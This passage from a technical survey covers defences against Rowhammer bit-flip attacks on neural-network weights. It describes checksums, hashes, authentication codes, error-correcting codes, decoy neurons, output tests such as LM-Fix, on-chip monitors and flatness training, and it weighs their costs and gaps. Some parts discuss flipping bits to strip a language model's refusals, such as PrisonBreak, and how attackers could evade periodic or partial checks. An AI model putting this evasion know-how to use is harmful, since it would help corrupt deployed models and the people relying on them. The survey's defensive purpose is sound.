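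With these measures, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 flips on ResNet-18. Most of the misses probably come from the 87 flips in 1,000 that hit lower bits. Those flips change the sum by 64 or less, so they change the signature only when the sum crosses a multiple of 128.

### Zeroing a damaged group

RADAR can keep a model running after a bit-flip attack by setting every weight in a damaged group to zero. This works because most weights are close to zero, and the flip has usually turned a small weight into a very large one. Zeroing a few hundred small weights does much less harm than keeping the large one. Li and colleagues measured accuracy after ten bit flips, with interleaved groups of different sizes.

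| Network | Accuracy before the attack | After ten flips | Weights per group | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 8 | 81.07% |
| ResNet-20 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 16 | 77.96% |
| ResNet-20 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 32 | 61.32% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 128 | 66.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 256 | 64.96% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 512 | 60.69% |

According to the paper's abstract, ResNet-18 recovers to above 69% accuracy, but in these results it recovers to about 66% with the smallest groups and about 61% with the largest. Those are drops of 5% and 13% relative to the original accuracy.

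Smaller groups need more signatures, and therefore more storage. Li and colleagues report 5.6 kilobytes of storage for ResNet-18, which matches two bits for every 512 weights. Groups of 128 weights gave the best recovery but need four times as much storage, about 23 kilobytes. In a simulated computer, the check added less than 1% to inference time.

These results are for image classifiers with 8-bit weights. They don't show whether a language model would still refuse harmful requests after losing several groups of weights. An operator with BF16 weights would have to adapt the sum. The design assumes the attacker doesn't know the key or the spacing and can't change the stored signatures, though the attacker may know about the checksum.

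### Hashing the weights

A hash mixes all the bits of its input, so a change in any bit can affect the result, not only a change in the leading one. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, use an 8-bit hash that processes a layer one weight at a time. It relies on a table T that contains the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. For each weight x, the machine combines x with the previous hash value h using XOR, an operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ, and looks up the result in the table:

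new h = T(h ⊕ x)

The table never gives the same output for two different inputs, so if one weight in the layer changes, the hash value changes at that point and stays different to the end. The check therefore always detects a single changed weight. If two or more weights change, a later change can restore the original hash value, with a probability of 1 in 256. Javaheripi and Koushanfar confirmed this rate by changing random values in a stream of 1,000.

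That is a much lower risk than the 50% chance of missing a pair in one RADAR group. But a HASHTAG mismatch identifies only the layer, which may contain millions of weights. Zeroing a whole layer would ruin the network, so the owner has to reload the weights.

HASHTAG saves time by hashing only the layers that a sensitivity analysis ranks as most vulnerable. It detected every attack by the standard gradient-guided search, sometimes with only one layer hashed, and raised no false alarms. It used less than 1.3 kilobytes of storage and less than 1% of inference time on an embedded GPU. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume the attacker may know which layers the owner hashes, but not the order in which the hash processes the weights. An adaptive attacker could therefore look for damaging bits in the other layers. Hashing every layer would prevent this, but the overhead would grow with the number of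 layers. Hashing every layer would also cover random faults. Javaheripi and Koushanfar leave these out as harmless, but Liu and Chen later found that they can occasionally ruin a language model.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar describe an earlier method, weight-encoding detection, which uses gradients to find sensitive weights and trains a small classifier to recognise flips in them. Such a classifier can miss a flip or raise an alarm over correct weights. A hash raises no such false alarms, because unchanged weights always produce the same value.

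In 2021, Guo, Liu and colleagues presented *ModelShield*, a software extension that hashes all the weights. It recomputes the hashes after the network finishes its calculation but before the user receives the result. The researchers measured the time for one image on an NVIDIA 1080 Ti with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, and with xxHash, a much simpler one.

| Network | Inference | Check with SHA-256 | Check with xxHash | Check with xxHash in parallel |
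|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 17.10 ms | 28.72 ms | 0.92 ms | 0.02 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.51 ms | 74.29 ms | 12.52 ms | 0.19 ms |
| VGG-11 | 21.03 ms | 164.20 ms | 22.12 ms | 0.37 ms |

Checking VGG-11's weights with SHA-256 takes more than seven times as long as running the model. xxHash is faster because it isn't designed to stop someone from constructing two inputs with the same hash. Guo and colleagues argue that a Rowhammer attacker has too little control over the bit flips to exploit this weakness.

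ModelShield saves the most time by using more of the GPU. A hash processes its input block by block, and each step needs the result of the previous one, so a layer of n blocks takes n − 1 steps however many processors are available. ModelShield splits the layer into c chunks, hashes them in parallel in n/c − 1 steps, and then hashes the c results in another c − 1 steps. The total is smallest when c is the square root of n. For 10,000 blocks, using 100 chunks reduces the total from 9,999 steps to 198. With this change, the check adds less than 2% to inference time on all three networks.

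### The cost of reading the weights twice

ModelShield's low overhead doesn't carry over directly to large language models. Reading the few million weights of these classifiers takes only a small part of the roughly 20 milliseconds needed for inference, so a second read adds little time. A language model that generates one answer at a time spends most of its time reading weights, so a second read would add much more overhead.

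Consider a model with 70 gigabytes of weights, such as 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, on a GPU that reads 3.35 terabytes per second:

70 GB / 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.021 seconds

The model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the GPU must read nearly all of the model's 70 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes at least 21 milliseconds and limits the model to about 48 tokens per second. If a separate program checks all the weights for every token, it has to read them from memory again, because the GPU's caches are far too small to hold them. This raises the minimum time per token to 42 milliseconds and limits the model to about 24 tokens per second. The operator would need about twice as many GPUs to generate the same amount of text at the same speed.

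The relative overhead of a full check is lower when the GPU answers many requests together. Each read of the weights then produces a token for every request in the batch, so arithmetic takes up more of the time. The check still adds 21 milliseconds of memory reads to each step.

Checking less often also reduces the overhead. A sample configuration from Spoczynski and Melara checks a running model every 30 seconds. At that interval, a full read of 21 milliseconds uses 0.07% of the memory's time. However, if a bit flips just after a check, the model can produce wrong output for 30 seconds, or about 1,400 tokens of a single answer, before the next check. That may be enough for an attacker who only wants the model to comply with one harmful request. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that an attack at run time can get around periodic checks.

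A check fused with the normal read avoids most of this overhead. When the processor reads weights for a multiplication, it also computes the signature from the same copy, so the only extra data it reads are the reference signatures. At RADAR's two bits for every 512 weights, these come to about 34 megabytes for the 70-gigabyte model, or 0.05% more traffic. The check still adds arithmetic, but with small batches the processor has spare capacity while it waits for memory. A fused check is harder to adopt than a separate program, because someone has to rewrite the GPU code that multiplies the weights or build the check into the chip.

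### Between the check and the use

A fused check also avoids a gap between checking a weight and using it. With a separate check, a bit can flip after a program checks the weight in memory and before the processor reads it again for inference. The check passes, but the answer is still wrong. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Verification on the CPU leaves such a gap, because the CPU hashes the model in main memory and then copies it to the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara propose moving the hashing to the GPU. Their software hashes chunks of the model in parallel and combines the results in a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes whose top value depends on every chunk. If the owner changes one layer, the software can update the tree without rehashing the rest of the model. Spoczynski and Melara expect this to reduce the time needed to check a 100-gigabyte model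 from minutes to seconds.

Their fault model includes attackers who control the host's operating system or change the weights in GPU memory after the first check. They assume the GPU's processing units and the CPU's security features can be trusted. Hashing on the GPU shortens the gap between checking the weights and using them, but doesn't remove it. The sample code for loading a model reads the file from disk once to hash it and again to load it, so the file could change in between. Even if the software hashes the weights in GPU memory, Rowhammer can flip a bit immediately afterwards, and the software won't detect it until the next check.

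ModelShield avoids this problem by checking the weights after they have been used. An attacker could escape detection only by restoring the original bits before the check. Guo and colleagues consider this impossible with Rowhammer, because a given memory cell flips in only one direction.

In every design, the machine also has to withhold the result until the check finishes. Otherwise, programs can still read corrupted data after the alarm, as in the GPUThor experiments with ECC on. A chat service that displays each token immediately would have to delay each one slightly or accept that some wrong text may reach the user before the alarm.

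### SILK: authentication as the weights arrive

A message authentication code (MAC) protects weights better than a checksum or an unkeyed hash, because an attacker without the key cannot compute a valid tag for altered weights. Smaller protected blocks require the processor to read more tags, but larger ones make it wait longer, since it cannot safely use any part of a block until the whole block has arrived.

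*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduces both overheads by hiding short checks in the weights. It is designed for accelerator chips that run language models with low-bit weights, and it also protects the intermediate data that the chip writes to memory. With 4-bit weights, each group of 512 weights carries a 36-bit check that depends on a secret key. The quantization tool changes the lowest bits of selected weights until together they encode this check.

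Changing a weight's lowest bit introduces a small error of one quantization step. SILK's tool chooses the bits that do the least harm and adjusts later weights to compensate. In TinyLlama, a small language model, storing checks in fixed bit positions raised perplexity by 29.5%, compared with 0.07% for SILK. SILK's average increase was below 0.4% for every 4-bit model tested.

Storing a check inside the data it protects changes that data, which can invalidate the check. SILK avoids this by leaving a unit's lowest bits, which hold the check, out of that unit's calculation. It includes them in the next unit's calculation instead, so a changed bit disturbs the checks that follow. After every 32 units, a separate 128-bit tag verifies the whole segment. These tags add only 0.2% to the size of the weights.

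The chip can begin calculating with a unit once that unit's check and the next one have passed. It keeps the results on the chip until the tag for the full segment passes, and discards them if the tag fails. Qi and colleagues estimate an attacker's chance of getting altered weights past the full check at about 1 in 2¹²² over the 64 failed attempts the chip allows before it locks the key.

SILK's fault model allows a much stronger attacker than RADAR's. The attacker may read, change, reorder or replay anything in external memory, but the chip itself is trustworthy. Qi and colleagues exclude denial of service, so an attacker could stop the model from running by causing 64 failed checks, though not make it use the altered weights in an answer.

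SILK added 0.41% to the time in a hardware simulation that read all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, at 4 bytes per clock cycle. A comparable design with separate MACs added 1.95%. At 16 bytes per cycle, SILK's overhead rose to 1.07%, but this figure assumes a faster cryptographic circuit that the researchers have yet to verify. Both speeds are low for a server. At the simulated circuit's 600 MHz clock, 4 bytes per cycle is 2.4 gigabytes per second, about 1,400 times slower than the GPU in the calculation above. The results are promising for small devices, but they don't show how much time SILK would add on a server GPU. The circuit and its buffers also take up space equal to 25% of the accelerator, and only a chip designer can add them.

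### Codes for individual weights

A code can make a weight harder to change, instead of detecting the change. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) replaces each 4-bit or 8-bit weight with a longer codeword. Turning 5 into −3 takes one bit flip in ordinary 4-bit storage, but in the paper's example with seven-bit codewords, an attacker has to flip all seven bits.

Velčický and colleagues tested three attacks on small image classifiers. On average, the attacks needed 6.6 to 7.6 times as many bit flips with 4-bit weights, and 11.3 to 12.4 times as many with 8-bit weights. The method required no retraining and did not change accuracy. The longer codewords take up 50% to 125% more memory. Velčický and colleagues describe the added time as negligible, but a large language model that has to read 50% more data for each token could take up to 50% longer.

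DeepNcode assumes that the attacker knows everything about the model and can flip any bit in data memory. The only limit is that the attacker cannot change the program that decodes the weights. This limit is reasonable for embedded devices that keep programs in flash memory, but on a server, programs run from ordinary memory, where Rowhammer might corrupt them too.

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) repairs flipped bits without using extra memory. It measures how much damage errors cause in each layer and protects the highest bits of the weights in the most sensitive layers with an error-correcting code. It stores the check bits in the lowest bits of weights in the less sensitive layers, arranged according to a secret key. The stronger of its two main codes corrects up to 12 wrong bits in a block and the lighter one corrects four, compared with one for SECDED.

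The key also spreads neighbouring weights across different blocks, much like interleaving in RADAR. Rahaman and colleagues tested this with the lighter code and 500 chosen flips in a ResNet-18 trained on ten image classes. When neighbouring weights shared a block, 22 blocks contained more errors than the code could correct, and accuracy fell to 10.1%, which is close to chance. With the weights spread out, no block had more than three errors and accuracy was 94.9%. SANAI also restored an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model after an attack with 160 flips, returning the model's score on a general knowledge test from 37% to its original 70%.

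SANAI's main fault model favours the defence, because errors occur only in the protected layers and never in those that carry the check bits. The lighter code protected about 10% of the weights, and an attacker who damages the rest can still succeed. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, SANAI corrected every error in the protected weights, but accuracy remained at 1.5% because of bit flips in the unprotected weights. When errors affected all layers of the ten-class network at a rate of 12%, accuracy was 89.3% with SANAI and 10.8% without protection.

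An error rate of 12% is also far above anything Rowhammer has produced on GPUs. The highest rate in the GPUThor study is about 0.004% of the bits. SANAI's results at high error rates matter more for chips that run at very low voltage. Against Rowhammer, it matters more whether SANAI protects the bits an adaptive attacker would choose.

Rahaman and colleagues also designed a circuit that checks weights as they enter the processor. It detects every single-bit flip without delaying the computation, and leaves the repair to software. The circuit adds 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator.

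### Where to keep signatures and keys

A reference signature is useful only if the attacker cannot change it to match the altered weights. Velčický and colleagues point out that flipping one more bit, in the stored checksum, would defeat RADAR. Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming the signatures are in SRAM on the processor chip, where the attacker cannot reach them. Storing them there is practical for 5.6 kilobytes of signatures. The 34 megabytes needed for a 70-gigabyte model are much harder to fit, and GPU software normally keeps data that must outlast a single computation in the GPU's ordinary memory.

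HASHTAG also assumes on-chip storage, but Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that its secrets would be safe in DRAM because they occupy less than 5 kilobytes, too small a target for Rowhammer. More recent measurements weaken this argument. At the highest bit-flip rate in the GPUThor study, measured with ECC off, 5 kilobytes would contain almost two flippable bits on average. A random flip in a stored hash would usually cause a false alarm and a reload rather than hide an attack, so the main danger is interrupted service.

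ModelShield uses no secret key and stores its hashes in ordinary memory. Guo and colleagues argue that an attacker could not adjust a hash to match altered weights, because that would require flipping many bits, some from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0, and they expect all the cells in one memory row to flip in the same direction. They put the chance of success with SHA-256 at 1 in 2¹²⁷. The argument holds only if the attacker is limited to Rowhammer flips. Several of the GPU attacks from 2026 used flips to take control of the whole machine, and someone with that control could alter the weights and compute new hashes.

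With a Merkle tree, the machine needs to protect only the root hash, which is 32 bytes with SHA-256. The operator could keep this hash outside the GPU. The program that computes the tree must still be trustworthy, since a compromised GPU could report the expected value without reading the weights.

The reference signatures and keys can be stored in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from other software, including the host's operating system. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), isolates an entire virtual machine and checks the integrity of its main memory, so reference values stored there have protection that weights in the GPU's memory lack. TDX can also produce attestation, which is signed evidence of the software running inside the virtual machine.

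Extending this protection to the GPU requires further hardware support. Spoczynski and Melara list hashing on the GPU as possible with current hardware, but their design needs TDX Connect for hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification. TDX Connect is an extension that links the isolated virtual machine to devices such as GPUs. They expect future products to encrypt GPU memory and provide isolated areas within the GPU. Isolation alone would not stop Rowhammer, because the attack needs no access to the protected memory. The weights therefore need an integrity check even inside a trusted environment, unless the hardware authenticates the contents of the GPU's memory.

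## Decoy neurons, test inputs and output monitors

Some integrity checks avoid the computation of a full hash by reading only a few weights that an attacker is likely to target. Others run the model and check its outputs for signs of damage. These methods usually need much less reference data than a full hash, but each misses some bit flips that a full hash would detect.

### Decoy neurons

Checking only the layers that look most vulnerable is unreliable, because the bits an attacker chooses depend on the data used to search for them. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroPots*, ran the standard gradient-guided search on ResNet-20 three times with different images. No layer had bits flipped in all three attacks. Their defence therefore makes a few places in the network more attractive to the attacker than the rest, and checks only those.

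The search ranks bits by gradient, which measures how strongly the network's error responds to a change in a weight. For a weight that leads from neuron i to neuron j:

gradient = activation of neuron i × error term of neuron j

A neuron's activation is its output for a given input. The error term measures how strongly the network's error responds to neuron j's total input. If neuron i's activation doubles and the error term stays the same, the gradients of all the weights leading out of neuron i double too. To increase these gradients, the model's owner enlarges the activation of a decoy neuron, which the paper calls a honey neuron.

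The owner picks decoys at random positions, usually in ten layers, and skips neurons that always output zero. Always choosing the most active neurons would make the decoys easy to guess. In image networks, a decoy is usually a whole feature map, the grid of outputs that one set of weights produces as it moves across the image.

Liu and colleagues enlarge the decoys' activations in one of two ways. The owner can retrain the network briefly with a target for each decoy's activation, or multiply the activation by a factor and divide the outgoing weights by the same factor. Suppose an activation of 0.5 is multiplied by a weight of 0.04 and contributes 0.02 to the next neuron. With a factor of 2, the activation is 1.0 and the weight 0.02, so the contribution is still 0.02. But a flip that adds 1 to the weight now raises the contribution by 1.0 instead of 0.5, so the search is more likely to choose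 it. The factors in the experiments ranged from 1.1 to 3.

During inference, the software adds up small groups of decoy weights and compares each sum with its reference signature. The hardware that runs the network can compute these sums, because the layer outputs the sum of the decoy weights when the decoy's input is 1 and every other input is 0. If a sum doesn't match, the software replaces that group with a clean copy from protected memory.

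In one attack on the classifier VGG-16, 10 of the 13 bit flips hit decoy weights. Restoring only those weights raised accuracy from 10.65% to 90.31%, compared with 91.3% before the attack. The other three flips did little harm alone because the attacker's search had selected them to add to the damage from earlier flips.

Liu and colleagues tested six image and speech classifiers with seven kinds of attack, 50 times each. They detected every attack but could not always restore accuracy. When the attacker didn't know about the decoys, accuracy returned to within three percentage points of the original in 85% to 90% of cases, depending on the attack. Against adaptive attackers who knew the method but not the decoys' positions, it did so in 75% to 82% of cases on average.

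The checks and repairs added 1.1% to 9.7% to inference time and 0.1% to 1.3% to storage. Adding the decoys lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points and made most of the networks easier to break if the checks failed. For example, breaking ResNet-20 took 16 bit flips without the decoys and five with them in an attack modelled on DeepHammer, a 2020 Rowhammer attack that flips at most one bit in each 4-kilobyte page of memory.

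The method assumes that the attacker follows gradients and doesn't know where the decoys are. It offers little protection against random faults, because decoy weights make up only about 0.5% of ResNet-34 and the check would miss flips in the rest. It may also fail against an attack that flips the sign bits of the largest weights without using gradients, because dividing the decoy weights by a factor makes them smaller and so less likely to be targeted.

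An attacker who knows where the decoys are can avoid them. To counter this, Liu and colleagues added more decoys and reduced the activations of other sensitive neurons. The attacker then needed between 82 and 243 flips on ResNet-20 instead of 14. Anyone who adds decoys to a public model may find it difficult to keep their positions secret, since comparing the model with the original would show which weights had changed. The gradient formula holds for any training objective, so decoys might also attract attacks on a language model's refusals, but Liu and colleagues tested only classifiers.

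### Shuffling channels and comparing scores

Also in 2023, *HammerDodger* (Gongye, Luo and colleagues) combined moving a model's weights around in memory with testing its outputs. The software regularly shuffles a network's channels, the parallel groups of weights within a layer. If it swaps channels 1 and 4 in one layer and makes the same swap in the inputs of the next, the network computes the same result. But the weights are now in different places in memory, so an attacker who has prepared to flip a particular bit probably hits an unimportant one.

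A random flip can still hit an important bit, so HammerDodger also monitors the network's logits, the scores it computes for each class before choosing an answer. The owner records the uncorrupted network's logits for 20 images. After each batch of normal work, the software runs the network on one of these images and measures how far the new logits are from the recorded ones. If the average distance over the 20 images exceeds a threshold, the software reloads the model from disk.

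For a ResNet-18 with 1,000 classes, the shuffling and monitoring reduced throughput from 86.3 to 85.1 images per second. A reload took 210 milliseconds. With a threshold below 6, the three networks tested kept nearly all their accuracy under attack.

The averaging delays detection. If damage raises each image's distance from 0 to 12 and the threshold is 6, the average passes the threshold only after 11 batches, or 1,408 images at the batch size in the experiments. Gongye and colleagues designed the monitor for attacks that reduce overall accuracy. It can miss an attack that affects only a few kinds of input, because 20 images may include none of those kinds.

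### A fixed test for language models

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter output test to language models. The model processes a fixed input, typically of 200 tokens, and computes a score for every possible next token. The software compares these scores with a stored reference from the correct model. Any difference counts as a fault, even if the most likely token is still the same.

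This test still reads nearly all the weights, because running the model uses them, but it doesn't require storing a signature for each group. Tahmasivand and colleagues put the reference data for detection at under 1 kilobyte. That is too small for a full list of scores over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, such as Llama 3's, so the software presumably stores a condensed form.

A changed weight alters the output of its layer, and later layers pass the change on. A very small change can disappear when a later calculation rounds its result. A longer test input makes the change more likely to reach the final output, but takes more time to process. Tahmasivand and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time, 500,000 times in each of ten models. The results from five of those models show the range.

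| Model and weight format | Detected with 1 token | Detected with 200 tokens | Added time with 200 tokens | Detected with 1,000 tokens | Added time with 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32-bit | 47.6% | 96.6% | 7.7% | 98.9% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit floating point | 8.1% | 97.1% | 2.2% | 99.2% | 8.9% |
| Phi 4 mini, 8-bit integer | 34.8% | 99.8% | 1.4% | 99.9% | 4.5% |
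| Qwen 2 7B, BF16 | 14.2% | 91.4% | 3.4% | 96.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama 2 13B, FP16 | 24.3% | 91.1% | 1.0% | 97.7% | 3.5% |

Across all ten models, the 200-token test detected an average of 94.7% of single flips. The paper also reports a rate of over 98% for this length, but only Phi 4 mini reached it. Detection was close to 100% when several bits flipped at once. On the 8-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B, the test detected every PrisonBreak attack, each of which flipped 5 to 25 bits, and every attack by a second published method. Neither method is designed to evade such a test.

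Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits of a weight and had no meaningful effect on perplexity, but other misses could be more serious. A language model uses a table to turn each input token into numbers, and looks up only the entries for the tokens it receives. If the model uses this table only for input, a 200-token test covers at most 200 entries, and a flip in any other entry leaves the scores unchanged. The test could leave more weights unchecked in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, but none of the ten models was of this type.

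The comparison also has to be exact. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the rounding, so the operator must run the test the same way each time to avoid false alarms.

In its strictest mode, LM-Fix runs the test after the model has written an answer and before the user sees it. The added times in the table are for this mode, with answers of up to 200 tokens. The relative overhead would be lower for longer answers. In this mode, a chat service also couldn't display text as the model writes it. LM-Fix can instead run the test alongside a user's request or at fixed intervals, such as every few minutes.

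### How LM-Fix repairs a weight

After a failed test, the software clears the cache, a small fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, and repeats the test. If the fault remains, it runs the test input again and compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the damaged layer. The wrong outputs in that layer show which columns of the weight matrix contain errors. The software then rotates the matrix by 90 degrees and repeats the comparison to find the rows. The damaged weights lie where these rows and columns cross.

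Solving linear equations then recovers the original values. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs 1, 2 and 3 by the weights 3, 5 and −2. The stored result is 3 + 10 − 6 = 7. If the second weight changes from 5 to −123, the result becomes 3 − 246 − 6 = −249, which is 256 too low. The input for that weight is 2, so the weight must be 128 too low, and adding 128 restores it to 5. Repairing several damaged weights requires several equations, which come from tests with different inputs. LM-Fix treats the weights' bits as integers in these calculations, so rounding cannot affect the repair.

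LM-Fix can restore up to 50 weights per layer. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that this is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model, but they don't give the times in seconds. The repair data is 1.9% to 5% of the model's size, or about 300 to 800 megabytes for a 16-gigabyte model. If the operator keeps it in ordinary GPU memory, Rowhammer could damage it too. A repaired weight stays in the same memory cells, where its bits can flip again. If faults keep returning, LM-Fix alerts the administrator.

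### Monitors built into the chip

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) monitors a model during normal requests, without a separate test input. Counters in the accelerator chip record statistics about each layer's activations, such as how many are close to zero and how widely they spread. A small classifier, trained on runs of intact and damaged models, uses these statistics to predict whether the weights have changed.

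Detection depends on which bit is flipped. In 32-bit weights, the monitor detected 95% to 98% of exponent flips, 90% to 93% of sign flips and 70% to 75% of mantissa flips. Overall detection reached 98% for image models and ranged from 74% to 95% for language models. In tests on image models, adaptive attackers who knew the statistics and tried to keep them normal still triggered detection at least 93.8% of the time.

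False alarms are a greater problem here than with a hash. In tests with a single random flip, the false alarm rate was 4.2%. If that rate applied to every request, a service with intact weights would get about 42 false alarms per 1,000 requests. Rahaman and colleagues leave the effect of legitimate input changes to future work.

To repair a model, BARE-AI looks for the layers whose statistics have changed most. In those layers, it resets a weight to the layer's original average if the weight is more than a set number of standard deviations away from it. This works well when a bit flip has made a small weight enormous. After 15 bit flips reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the repair restored it to 67.4%.

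The same repair did much less for language models. After 100 flips reduced Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 67.3% to 22%, the repair restored only five percentage points. It also cannot find flips that leave a weight within its layer's normal range, as in the SBFA experiments. Sign flips are hard to detect for a similar reason. If the layer's average weight is near zero, 0.3 and −0.3 are about equally far from it, so the filter cannot tell the damaged weight from an intact one. In a small ResNet-18, 100 sign flips lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 29.3%, and the repair raised it only to 46.9%.

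The monitor relies on counters that only a chip designer can add. It adds about 10% to inference time, or 6% with fewer counters, and less than 4% to the chip's area. These figures come from a design for a very small neural network on the chip. The detection rates come from a larger group of classifiers running in software, so they may not hold for the on-chip design.

### How often to check

A check that takes c seconds and runs every T seconds uses c/T of the available time. A flip at a random moment goes undetected for T/2 seconds on average, assuming the next check catches it. The table applies these formulas to the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier calculation, with each check taking 21 milliseconds.

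| Interval between checks | Minimum share of GPU time | Average time before detection | Tokens of one answer in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.1% | 0.5 seconds | 24 |
| 30 seconds | 0.07% | 15 seconds | 720 |
| 5 minutes | 0.007% | 150 seconds | 7,200 |

The value of a periodic check also depends on how long an attack takes. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepHammer reduced an image classifier's accuracy to chance with 13 flips in 66 seconds, or about one flip every five seconds. A check every 30 seconds could interrupt such an attack after about six flips. Gongye and colleagues shuffled channels every second for the same reason, since they expected an attacker to need dozens of seconds to flip a chosen bit. But if a single flip can ruin the model, a periodic check can only limit how long the damage lasts.

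Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that even long intervals are safe because Rowhammer is slow. They say the GPUHammer experiments needed about 30 hours per memory bank to cause an effective flip. However, Lin and colleagues spent those 30 hours scanning a whole bank for bits that would flip, and each attempt lasted only 128 milliseconds. The search need not change the victim's weights, so an integrity check may not detect it. Once an attacker has found a suitable bit, flipping it again can take far less than 30 hours.

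The search has also become much faster. GPUHammer found eight flips, one for every 15 hours of scanning. With ECC off, the later GPUThor attack by Lin and colleagues produced up to about 1,500 flips an hour on the same type of card, or 125 in five minutes, although most would probably miss the bits an attacker wants. With ECC on, silent errors are far rarer, so the margin is much larger.

An operator can check the weights after use, as ModelShield does, and hold each finished answer until the next check passes. This way, the operator does not have to assume anything about the attacker's speed. With a check every second, answers would wait half a second on average, plus the time for the check.

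## Training for a flatter loss surface

A developer can also try to train a model so that a wrong weight does less harm. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct answers. Researchers often picture the loss as the height of a surface above all possible settings of the weights, with training as a descent into a valley. A small change to the weights raises the loss much less in a wide, flat valley than in a narrow one. Several training methods are designed to find flat valleys, and one of them, Hessian-aware training, is meant specifically to limit the damage from bit flips.

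### Curvature and small errors

Suppose w stands for the trained weights and an error adds δ to them. A second-order Taylor expansion estimates the new loss from the shape of the surface at w:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how each slope changes with each weight. At the end of training the slopes are close to zero, so the last term matters most.

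If an error changes only weight i, by an amount d, the last term is ½Hᵢᵢd², where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature along that weight. With a curvature of 4, a change of 0.001 raises the loss by ½ × 4 × 0.001², or 0.000002, and halving the curvature would halve that increase.

Now suppose that small random errors shift every weight independently, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The terms that involve two different weights cancel on average, and the expected increase in loss is:

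½σ² × (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + H₃₃ + …)

The sum in brackets is the Hessian trace. It measures the average harm from small random errors, so a method that lowers it should help against them. An attacker looks for the most harmful change, so for small changes the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, is a better measure of the risk from an attack.

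### The size of a bit flip

The expansion describes the loss surface near the trained weights, but the most damaging bit flips move a weight far from its trained value. In the earlier example, flipping the top exponent bit changed 0.002 to 6.8 × 10³⁵. The formula predicts that the loss will rise by about 9 × 10⁷¹ with a curvature of 4, and by about 5 × 10⁷¹ with half that curvature. Both predictions are meaningless because the curvature at 0.002 contains almost no information about the loss so far away. Hong and colleagues likewise contrast single bit flips with ordinary numerical changes, which usually reduce accuracy gradually.

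A small example shows that a lower trace need not reduce the damage from an exponent flip. A network multiplies its input, 1, by a weight of 0.2, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by a weight of 0.8 to give 0.16. If the loss is half the squared error and the output is correct, the curvatures are 0.8² = 0.64 for the first weight and 0.2² = 0.04 for the second, so the trace is 0.68. Changing both weights to 0.4 gives the same output for every input but cuts the trace by more than half, to 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Flipping the top exponent bit of the first weight multiplies that weight by 2¹²⁸ in both networks, so both produce the same wrong output.

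The flatness argument is stronger for quantized weights. If the largest weight in an 8-bit layer is 0.5, flipping a weight's leading bit changes it by about 0.504. With a curvature of 4, the estimated rise in loss is ½ × 4 × 0.504², or about 0.51, and halving the curvature reduces it to 0.25. The estimate is rough because 0.504 is still a large change for a trained weight, but flatness could plausibly make a difference for a change of this size.

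The weights with the highest curvature may also differ from those an attacker chooses. In *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale Using Sketched Methods* (2025), Fernandez found that the directions of greatest curvature tend to concentrate on a network's larger weights. But most of the weights hit in the attacks that Li and colleagues studied for RADAR were small. A small weight can still have high curvature, though.

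### Estimating the trace

A network with 11 million weights has a Hessian H with 121 trillion entries, too many to compute during training. In 1989, Michael Hutchinson published a method that estimates the trace without computing all of H. The software draws a random vector z in which each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and calculates zᵀHz. Standard training software can compute the product Hz by differentiating twice, without storing H.

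The method works because the square of +1 or −1 is always 1, so each diagonal entry of H is added unchanged. Each off-diagonal entry is multiplied by the product of two different entries of z, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so these terms average to zero.

Take a network with two weights whose Hessian has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). The trace is 3 + 2 = 5.

| Random vector z | Hz | zᵀHz |
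|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 3) | 7 |
| (1, −1) | (2, −1) | 3 |
| (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) | 3 |
| (−1, −1) | (−4, −3) | 7 |

The average of the four results is 5, which is the correct trace. A single draw gives either 3 or 7, so the software averages several draws to get a more reliable estimate.

### Adding the trace to the loss

Pranto and colleagues proposed Hessian-aware training in April 2025. It adds the estimated trace to the quantity that training minimises:

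training objective = ordinary loss + λ × Hessian trace

The number λ sets how much accuracy training may give up for flatness. Pranto and colleagues used 1 for networks that recognise handwritten digits, 0.01 for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, and 0.001 for networks with a thousand classes.

A low trace doesn't guarantee a flat surface, because the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, which are negative in directions where the surface curves downwards. A Hessian with eigenvalues of 50 and −50 has a trace of zero, although the surface curves sharply in both directions. Pranto and colleagues also compute the 50 largest eigenvalues, which would reveal the positive eigenvalue in this example. Penalizing the trace flattens the surface when the trace is positive, but pushing a negative trace lower makes the surface curve more.

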